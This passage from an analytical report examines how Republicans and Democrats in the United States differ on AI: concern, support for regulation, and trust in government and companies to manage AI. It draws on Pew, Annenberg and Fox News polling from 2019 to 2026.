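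Rafe and Das did not weight the responses in this model, so its results may not match the US population. They also caution that the link between using AI and optimism could run in either direction. The model covers 4,538 of the survey's 5,410 respondents. Because its scale has no value for "not sure", it probably leaves out many uncertain people, who are more common among less educated and lower-income adults.

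Rafe and Das single out only gender and Hispanic ethnicity among the background traits, so it remains unclear how much education and income matter separately. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) notes that earlier surveys have not found a consistent relationship between either one and attitudes to AI.

*Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) uses older data from a larger sample of 32,330 people, whom Pew surveyed by phone in 20 economies, including the United States, in 2019 and 2020. Age, sex and education were each related to whether people thought AI was good for society, but the effects were small. The models explained only 14% to 19% of the variation in opinion, even though they also included religiousness, trust in institutions, views of science, exposure to science news and the economy where each person lived. Results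 for the United States alone, or since ChatGPT's release, could differ. If they are similar, age, sex and education are poor predictors of what an individual thinks of AI, even when group averages clearly differ.

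## Where do Republicans and Democrats differ?

Republicans and Democrats are about equally concerned about AI. Majorities of both parties want more regulation, though the majority is larger among Democrats. They differ more over whom they trust to manage AI, and the party that trusted the government more in 2024 now trusts it less than the other does. Concern, support for regulation and trust are separate attitudes, since a person can worry about AI and want strict rules for it but have no trust in the government that would write them.

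### Concern about AI

In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and the share of Republicans was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the difference had disappeared, with 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans mainly concerned. Mahoning Matters, a local news site, reports that 39% of each party felt equally concerned and excited in the 2025 survey, while 11% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats were mainly excited.

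The parties converged only after 2023. Concern rose steeply in both between 2021 and 2023, reaching 46% among Democrats and about 59% among Republicans. Over the next two years, it rose by 5 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*), so the national figure changed little. McClain and Park do not split the June 2026 answers by party, so it is unclear whether the two parties are still equally concerned.

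Democrats now appear slightly more pessimistic than Republicans about AI's effect over the next 20 years. The table gives the February 2026 survey results from Gottfried and colleagues.

| Expected impact of AI | Positive (%) | Equally both (%) | Negative (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On society: Republicans | 19 | 32 | 37 | 12 |
| On society: Democrats | 14 | 30 | 43 | 13 |
| On them personally: Republicans | 25 | 27 | 29 | 18 |
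| On them personally: Democrats | 21 | 27 | 33 | 18 |

The 6-point gap between the parties in pessimism about society is probably real, since chance could produce a gap of about 3 points. The 4-point gaps on personal impact are only just larger than that. Familiarity with AI doesn't explain these gaps. Democrats and Republicans are about equally likely to use chatbots (50% and 49%). More Democrats have heard a lot about AI (53% against 45%), but people who have heard a lot tend to be more hopeful, so this should make Democrats less pessimistic, not more.

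The parties are further apart on job security. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers a survey of 1,330 US citizens from February and March 2026. Among employed respondents, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. Democrats may do more work that AI can take over, or they may be more pessimistic about the economy while a Republican is president.

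### Regulation

McClain and colleagues found that in August 2024, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Pew asked a similar question about chatbots in July 2023, but only of people who had heard of ChatGPT. Of those, 67% feared too little regulation and 31% feared too much, according to Pew Research Center (2023). The magazine Governing reports that 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats feared too much regulation. Hardly anyone skipped the question, so about six in ten Republicans and nearly three-quarters of Democrats must have feared too little.

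The party gap was about 14 points in 2023 and 9 points in 2024, but this is weak evidence that the parties moved closer together. Pew asked the 2023 question only of people who had heard of ChatGPT, and it did not offer "not sure" as an answer, which 16% of adults chose in 2024.

Other pollsters also found majorities of both parties in favour of regulation in 2026, though the size of the gap between them depends heavily on the question. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters three months later, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said AI regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, a gap small enough to be due to chance (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

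A likely reason for the difference is that Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done so far, which by early 2026 largely meant judging a Republican administration. Some Democrats who said "too little" may have been expressing distrust of that administration as well as a wish for stricter rules. Fox asked about priorities rather than the government's record, so its question is probably a better guide to what each party wants.

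Two more polls from 2026 agree, though both come from organisations with a political interest. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates tighter AI regulation, found that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by the Democratic-aligned polling firm Change Research, Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats, but more of them wanted it than opposed it, even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result. The sponsors' politics are unlikely to explain why all four polls agree, since Annenberg is a university centre and a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly run the Fox poll.

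Republicans are much less supportive than Democrats of some ways of regulating AI. In an older poll by Monmouth University, 70% of Democrats but 36% of Republicans supported a federal agency for AI. In the Fox poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

### Trust in government and companies

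Pew asked about confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" in August 2024 and February 2026. It also asked about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The table, from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, shows the percentage who had not too much confidence or none.

| Low confidence in | Year | All adults (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
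|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| The US government | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| US companies | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| US companies | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government. By 2026, Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to lack it, a swing of 29 points. That figure combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error. If each party's margins of error in 2024 were similar to those in 2026, the combined margin is about 4.5 points, so chance cannot account for the swing.

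The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government on AI rose 20 points, while the share of Republicans who say this fell 9 points. Most Republicans (61%) still have little or no confidence in it. Nationally, the share with no confidence at all rose from 21% to 26%, while the share with "not too much" confidence stayed at 41%.

Changes in who belongs to each party could explain only a small part of this. Even if every newcomer to the Democratic group lacked confidence in the government and nobody else changed their mind, newcomers would have to make up more than two-fifths of all Democrats to raise the figure from 54% to 74%, which is not plausible in 18 months.

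The national share with low confidence in companies stayed at 59% because the parties moved in opposite directions. Low confidence rose by 6 points among Democrats and fell by 7 among Republicans. It had been 1 point more common among Republicans and became 12 points more common among Democrats.

### The European Union, China and the AI race

In March 2025, Pew asked Americans how much they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU. More Democrats trusted the EU (54%) than the United States (36%). Most people in both parties distrusted China (81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats).

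The March 2025 results are not directly comparable with the 2024 and 2026 results on confidence. The March 2025 survey asked about trust in "the U.S.", which people could take to include state governments or the courts, while the 2024 and 2026 surveys asked about confidence in "the U.S. government". In March 2025, 44% of adults had at least some trust in the U.S., while in February 2026, 25% had at least some confidence in the government. Much of that difference may come from the wording, so it is safer to compare the parties within each survey than to treat the results as a trend.

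Republicans care more than Democrats about the United States being ahead in AI. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the country to lead the world in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Age could explain part of this gap, since Republicans tend to be older and 56% of adults aged 65 and over held this view, compared with 26% of those under 30.

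Only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said the United States is now more advanced than China in AI, while 30% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats said China is more advanced. About a third of each party were not sure. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries (60% vs. 45%).

### Does trust depend on who is president?

Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president in August 2024, and Donald Trump, a Republican, was president in February 2026. A simple explanation for the reversal is that people trust the government more to regulate AI when their own party holds the White House.

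Fox News polls are a useful check because they measured, under both presidents, registered voters' confidence that the government could "properly regulate" AI. In April 2023, under Biden, 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans had at least some confidence. In June 2025, under Trump, 30% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans did. The parties' positions had nearly reversed, while confidence among all voters barely changed (39% and 38%). In January 2026, supporters of MAGA, Trump's political movement, were the most confident of the main groups Fox News listed, at 57%.

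Pew's figures fit a simple swap between the parties less neatly. In such a swap, 54% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats would have lacked confidence in 2026, but the actual figures were 61% and 74%. This suggests that confidence also fell for reasons unrelated to party. The Next Web, a technology news site, links the public's distrust to the government's failure to produce a coherent framework for AI, including an executive order that it scrapped. That might explain a general loss of confidence, but not why confidence rose among Republicans. The June 2026 executive order on AI cannot have played any part, because Pew had finished its survey in February. The size of the general loss is also unclear, since Fox found that overall confidence had slipped only to 36% by January 2026.

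The main rival explanation is that Democrats and Republicans are responding to a change in policy. Trump replaced Biden's approach to AI, and The Washington Times (2026) describes the new administration as focused on deregulation, infrastructure and national competitiveness. That gives Democrats who want stricter rules good reason to doubt the government, and Republicans who feared too much regulation reason to feel reassured. Democrats' higher trust in the EU fits this explanation because the EU has a comprehensive AI law, though they may simply think better of the EU in general.

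The timing gives some support to the White House explanation. In late March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Republicans were already 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI. Few people can have known much about the new administration's AI policy by then. However, Pew has no answers to the same question from Biden's presidency, so the gap may not have been new.

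People's views of the president also affect how they judge AI regulation. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled it better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Annenberg treats this as a sign that AI is relatively unpolarised, which is fair as a comparison between issues, but 65 points is still a large gap. An experiment could better separate party from policy by showing everyone the same AI rules and varying which president was said to have proposed them.

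The shift in trust in companies is harder to explain by party control, because an election doesn't change who runs them. Party control could still have an indirect effect, since people who expect the government to regulate companies well may also expect the companies to behave better. Alternatively, Democrats may see technology firms as allies of the Trump administration. That would fit the direction of the change, but Pew didn't ask about this in any of these surveys.

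Another poll suggests that the parties have moved apart on AI companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks companies by reputation, found that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024. Two years later, according to The Washington Times, Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of them. That may be an exaggeration, because 35% of Democrats in the same poll said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans. People can become more positive about AI while disliking the companies that make it, but the 9-point difference suggests a smaller divide, closer to the 12-point gap in Pew's survey.
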